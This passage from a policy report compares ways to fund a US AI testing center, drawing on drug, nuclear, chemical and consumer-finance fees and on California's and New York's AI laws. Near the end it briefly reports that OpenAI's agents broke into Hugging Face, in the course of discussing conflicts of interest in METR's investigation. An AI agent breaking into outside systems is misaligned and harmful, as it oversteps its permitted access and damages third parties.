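The safety evidence is mixed. GAO found that FDA or the manufacturers had withdrawn, for safety reasons, about 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and about 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. The difference is small and varies with the years compared. In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter and others reached a similar conclusion in a longer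 2012 paper. If they are right, the harm came from the deadlines, which Congress could just as easily have attached to an appropriation.

The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. These estimates depend heavily on how much each new drug helped.

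The evidence of industry influence is stronger for what FDA spent the fees on. Drug companies wanted faster approvals, and until 2002 FDA could not use the fees to monitor drugs already on sale. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, and in 2007 Congress greatly expanded the use of fees for monitoring. Before each five-year renewal, FDA still negotiates its targets with the companies that pay the fees. Since 2007 it has also had to consult patient and consumer groups, which do not pay fees.

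The fees have not fully protected FDA from budget fights. Automatic spending cuts in 2013 froze more than $80 million in fees that companies had already paid, until Congress released the money the next year. In April 2025, the health department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said it would spare reviewers. During the government shutdown that fall, FDA could not accept new applications that required a fee.

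### Nuclear fees that follow the budget

Congress decides each year how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may spend, and the commission then bills the industry for most of it. It charges by the hour for work on a particular license and spreads the remaining cost among license holders through yearly fees. In fiscal 2024 it had to recover roughly $800 million of a $944 million budget, and the yearly fee for each operating power reactor was about $5.5 million.

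The fees the commission charges the industry go to the Treasury and offset the commission's appropriation, so only the difference counts against a spending cap. If appropriators cut the commission's budget by $50 million, they would save the industry money but free almost nothing for other programs.

The commission is also in a better negotiating position than FDA. A permanent law requires it to recover its costs, so there is no periodic fee renewal at which reactor owners can bargain over review targets. They can still lobby Congress, which in 2019 capped the yearly fee for power reactors at its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation, and in 2024 ordered lower hourly rates for companies designing advanced reactors. Startups had complained that hourly fees discouraged them from talking to the regulator early, when its advice would help most.

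A fee-based regulator can shrink along with its industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission hired for a wave of new reactors in the 2000s, but companies built few of them and closed several old ones. The commission's budget fell from about $1.07 billion in fiscal 2010 to about $910 million in 2019. Each closure left fewer owners to share the fixed costs, which gave the remaining owners another reason to press for budget cuts.

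### Chemical reviews and missed deadlines

The 2016 reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act is named after Senator Lautenberg, who had steered the Chemical Safety Board through Congress. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide whether a new chemical is safe enough to sell, normally within 90 days. The EPA must also evaluate the risks of chemicals already in use, normally within three years and at most three and a half.

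Congress let EPA charge companies up to 25% of the cost of the work, and appropriators had to supply the rest. EPA's first fee schedule, in 2018, charged $16,000 to review a new chemical and $1.35 million to evaluate an existing one, split among its manufacturers. EPA later said it had collected about half of what the law allowed.

In January 2023 GAO reported that EPA had missed the deadline for nine of its first ten evaluations of existing chemicals and had finished less than 10% of its new-chemical reviews within 90 days. EPA must by law refund the fee when it finishes a new-chemical review late, but companies often agreed to pause the review period because refusing might lead to a rejection.

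EPA officials blamed a lack of resources, and GAO agreed that staffing was a problem. But GAO also found that EPA had not worked out what staff and skills the program would need, a problem that money alone would not have fixed. EPA did not publish a fuller estimate of the program's costs, $146.8 million a year, until 2024, when it raised its fees to recover a quarter of that, about $36.7 million. The fee for reviewing a new chemical rose to $37,000, and the fee for an evaluation rose to almost $4.3 million.

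It also took work to identify the companies that owed the money. In early 2020, firms that imported finished goods containing one of the chemicals learned they might have to pay part of the cost of evaluating it. EPA then announced that it would not pursue them.

These results do not show that user fees fail, because EPA set the fees too low and they covered too small a share of the cost. The law also made them temporary. EPA's power to charge them would expire at the end of fiscal 2026 unless Congress renewed it, which gave the industry a chance to renegotiate the terms.

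### A permanent source and a director who declined it

Congress went furthest in protecting a regulator's budget when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rather than directly from the lenders it polices. Each quarter, its director requests the amount "reasonably necessary", up to a yearly limit. Congress set that limit at 12% of the central bank's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, which came to about $823 million in fiscal 2025.

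Opponents of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau spent years trying to put it under yearly appropriations. A group of payday lenders argued that its permanent funding violated the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2022. In May 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 7 to 2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for which officials may spend it. A permanent source of funding for an AI testing body would therefore probably survive a similar challenge.

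The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, which protects it from annual appropriations fights, but it lost much of that protection in 2025. In February its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau had enough in reserve and needed nothing for the next quarter. In April the administration tried to dismiss close to 1,500 of the bureau's roughly 1,700 employees, and the plan went to court. In July Congress lowered the limit on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, or about $446 million. The Justice Department then argued that the Federal Reserve had no "earnings" to give the bureau while the Federal Reserve was running at a loss. A judge rejected that argument in December, and Vought requested $145 million in January 2026.

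Permanent funding protected the bureau from hostile appropriators for about 14 years. It could not protect the bureau from its own director, and it made the bureau a more tempting target for a single change in the law. Fixed multi-year funding, such as NHTSA's infrastructure money, is a milder version of permanent funding, but it runs out.

### Loans, borrowed staff and donors

The Commerce Department could fund its AI center without waiting for Congress. IFP estimates that the center needs $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it, and suggests starting with NIST's main research account. That account holds about $1.1 billion, and NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of it. Raising the center's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of that flexible money. The transfer would be lawful and quick, but it would take money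 from other laboratories that the administration already proposes to cut.

The department also has a Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It could buy equipment or cover a burst of hiring, but salaries would need funding again the next year. Other agencies could buy tests from the center under the Economy Act, which lets one agency pay another for services. They could also lend it staff, though doing so without repayment would normally need an exemption like the one Congress gave the National Cyber Director. IFP thinks these smaller measures together would not pay for even its limited $26 million version.

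Bodies that rely on another agency's money have a poor record of independence, as NIST's reliance on Defense Department money for computer security showed.

The EPIC Act would add private money by creating a nonprofit foundation for NIST. Members introduced it in the 2023–24 Congress and again in the next one. Companies and philanthropies could give to the foundation, which would pay for fellowships, joint projects with industry and other work that NIST finds hard to do itself. IFP supports the bill but says the center would still need appropriations for its core work.

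The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has had such a foundation since the 1990s. It has supported large projects with drug companies, but in 2018 NIH stopped a $100 million trial of whether moderate drinking protects the heart. Five alcohol companies had pledged about two-thirds of the money through the foundation, and an internal review found that NIH staff had sought their funding and that the trial's design favored a good result for alcohol. A donation from an AI company to a foundation that trained the government's testers would raise similar suspicions, even if the company asked for nothing in return.

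### California's computing program, which waits for money

California has avoided one kind of unfunded mandate by making a duty conditional on funding. SB 53, its 2025 AI safety law, would set up a consortium of 14 unpaid members to design and estimate the cost of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who cannot afford commercial services. That section takes effect "only upon an appropriation", according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database.

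The state has made no such appropriation. It left CalCompute out of its budget in a May 2026 review, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The UC CalCompute Coalition, which lobbies for the program, had explained that the state could not form the consortium without the money. But the section sets no minimum amount, so a small sum for a few staff and the members' travel would apparently have been enough.

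An outside group already working with the state's Government Operations Agency then formed its own consortium, with the agency's approval. It includes researchers from seven California universities and plans to publish a report by 1 January 2027, the date in SB 53. The group is mapping the computing power that public institutions already have and who still needs more. The section never took effect, so its membership rules do not bind the volunteers. Those rules would have given three seats to labor representatives chosen by the speaker of the Assembly and three to public interest groups chosen by a Senate committee.

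A conditional duty has some advantages over an ordinary unfunded one. No agency is breaking the law, and nobody can blame officials for missing a deadline that does not apply. But a Californian who wants CalCompute has no duty to enforce, whereas environmental groups could sue the Chemical Safety Board over its reporting rule because that duty existed. Legislators still got credit for CalCompute when SB 53 passed, as Mayhew's theory would predict. In August 2026 the state's list of required reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, still showed the CalCompute framework as due in January.

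On 16 November the Government Operations Agency recommended setting up CalCompute as a publicly owned resource that independent researchers could use to test advanced models. It proposed funding CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers will pay to independent verification organizations. California only recently created the framework for those organizations, in SB 813, and the state has until January 2028 to certify them, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A 10% surcharge would raise $10 million a year only if developers spent $100 million a year on verification. If the state relied on the surcharge alone, CalCompute would wait at least another year, and probably longer.

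The same recommendations would give the state several expensive new responsibilities. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists mandatory standards, power to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, and limits on AI that designs its own successors.

California legislators have usually kept control of fee money. A draft of AB 1405, the law that creates a state register of AI auditors, capped the auditors' enrollment fees at the reasonable cost of running the register and let the agency spend them only "upon appropriation by the Legislature", according to Legiplex, a bill tracker. A version of the 2024 safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed had the same condition, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. Auditors or developers could therefore pay their fees while the agency waited for a budget vote to use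 the money.

A proposed California ballot measure would have created a state AI commission and a fund to pay for it. Companies would have paid registration fees that rose with their revenue and yearly charges of up to 0.5% of their California revenue (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). If the registration fees were not enough to start the commission, the state could have advanced up to $10 million. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected such a measure to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by the industry.

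### New York's charge on developers

New York linked funding to its AI safety mandate from the beginning. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

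The act calls a company a large frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and if it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million the year before. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars such a company from developing or operating a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the department's costs. The department divides these costs among the developers "in pro rata shares". A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a firm of this size. One that fails to pay can owe an additional amount equal to its unpaid share.

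The bill text from the New York State Senate requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and normally to send a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months. From 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report. The charge covers all direct and indirect costs of administering the act, so the department does not have to argue each year that the industry should pay.

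The legislature keeps some control, because New York's constitution forbids payments from state funds without an appropriation. The department already charges banks and insurers this way. A 2022 budget bill, LegiScan's *NY A09008*, extended these charges to virtual currency firms.

It is too early to judge the results. The state announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November the office had opened registration for developers (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The charge begins only in January, so the state presumably paid the start-up costs from other money.

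The attorney general can sue developers for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and announced a separate AI unit on 17 November. The section on charges does not mention the attorney general's office, so part of the enforcement may still depend on ordinary budgets.

*New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (StateScoop, 2026) describes a proposal to expand regulators' duties, with independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possible limits on developers' computing power. If legislators put these duties in the same article of state law, the existing charge would apply to them automatically. Congress gave NIST and NHTSA new duties without such an arrangement.

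### A levy that raises $84 million

Suppose Congress wanted five AI developers to pay for the center's full $84 million, and that their yearly revenues were $50 billion, $40 billion, $15 billion, $4 billion and $1 billion, or $110 billion in total. These companies and figures are invented. A levy in proportion to revenue would take about 0.076% of each company's revenue, or 76 cents from every $1,000.

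| Developer | Revenue | Equal shares | In proportion to revenue | $1 million each, then in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $16.8 million | $38.2 million | $36.9 million |
| B | $40 billion | $16.8 million | $30.5 million | $29.7 million |
| C | $15 billion | $16.8 million | $11.5 million | $11.8 million |
| D | $4 billion | $16.8 million | $3.1 million | $3.9 million |
| E | $1 billion | $16.8 million | $0.8 million | $1.7 million |

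Equal shares would cost E 1.7% of its revenue and A 0.03%, which would favor the largest company. Shares in proportion to revenue would avoid this, but the center would then depend on A and B for 82% of its money. A flat fee of $1 million per company would reflect that testing a small company's model can cost as much as testing a large one's. New York's law does not define what its "pro rata" shares are proportional to, and the choice could change E's bill twentyfold.

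Suppose A's revenue halves. If Congress has fixed the total, as with the nuclear fees, the other four make up the difference, and B's bill rises from $30.5 million to $39.5 million even though B has not grown. If Congress has fixed the rate, everyone else's bill stays the same and the center loses $19 million, or about 55 jobs at IFP's estimate of $350,000 a person.

The center would also need money before developers paid their first bills. If it billed quarterly, after the work was done, it would have to cover at least three months of costs, or $21 million, from an appropriation or a loan. Congress could also ask developers to fund a reserve. Half a year's budget is $42 million, and collecting it over three years would raise the levy to $98 million a year, or 0.089% of revenue.

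A single state would have a smaller sales base. If 15% of the companies' sales were in California, the ballot measure's maximum rate of 0.5% would bring in $82.5 million, so the state would have to charge nearly that rate to pay for a center of this size. A company could also dispute which sales count as Californian.

### Objections to making the industry pay

The most common objection to fees is that a regulator will go easy on the companies that pay it. The drug fees give this objection some support, mainly because companies help set the targets every five years and can threaten to oppose renewal. A levy fixed by law, which companies owe whatever the tests find, gives them much less leverage. The risk is greater when a company pays its examiner directly. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Next Web,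 OpenAI supplied the roughly $400,000 in free credits used for the work, and METR relied on a model from the same family as the attackers. A public fund could have bought the same computing power without raising doubts about whether METR softened its findings, though these facts do not show that it did.

Congress can capture a regulator too. Appropriators have withheld money from offices that annoyed them, and a president can stop a center from publishing its results, as happened in June 2026. Having companies fund an agency instead of taxpayers changes which pressure on it is strongest, but every source of money brings some pressure.

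A second worry, strongest among conservatives, is that an agency with its own income escapes control by elected legislators. This is a fair complaint about the consumer finance bureau, since committees lost their usual yearly chance to question its budget and attach conditions. It applies much less to drug and nuclear fees or New York's AI fees, where a legislature still approves the spending. There, the danger is that the legislature will keep fee money from the agency. From the early 1990s to 2011, Congress let the patent office collect something like $800 million to $1 billion more in fees than it allowed the office to spend, money that could have paid for more examiners as patent applications piled up. A fee law can reduce this risk by putting surplus money in a fund reserved for the agency, as Congress did for the patent office in 2011.

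Some companies would also object to paying for work that benefits everyone else. Part of the center's job is to test Chinese models, and the Chinese developers would probably pay nothing. The nuclear fee law has a reasonable solution, which is to exclude some work, including generic homeland security activities, from the amount that license holders must cover and have taxpayers pay for it. A levy could do the same for work on foreign models and international standards, but that part of the budget would then depend on yearly appropriations.

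Revenue can also fall while the need for oversight remains. An AI company that goes bankrupt stops paying, but other people may keep using its models, especially if they have already downloaded them. Fixing the total to be collected protects the regulator until the surviving companies refuse to carry the cost, which is how the nuclear industry won its cap. A reserve helps more in a sudden slump, and a minimum appropriation helps more in a long one, though the legislature has to vote for it every year.
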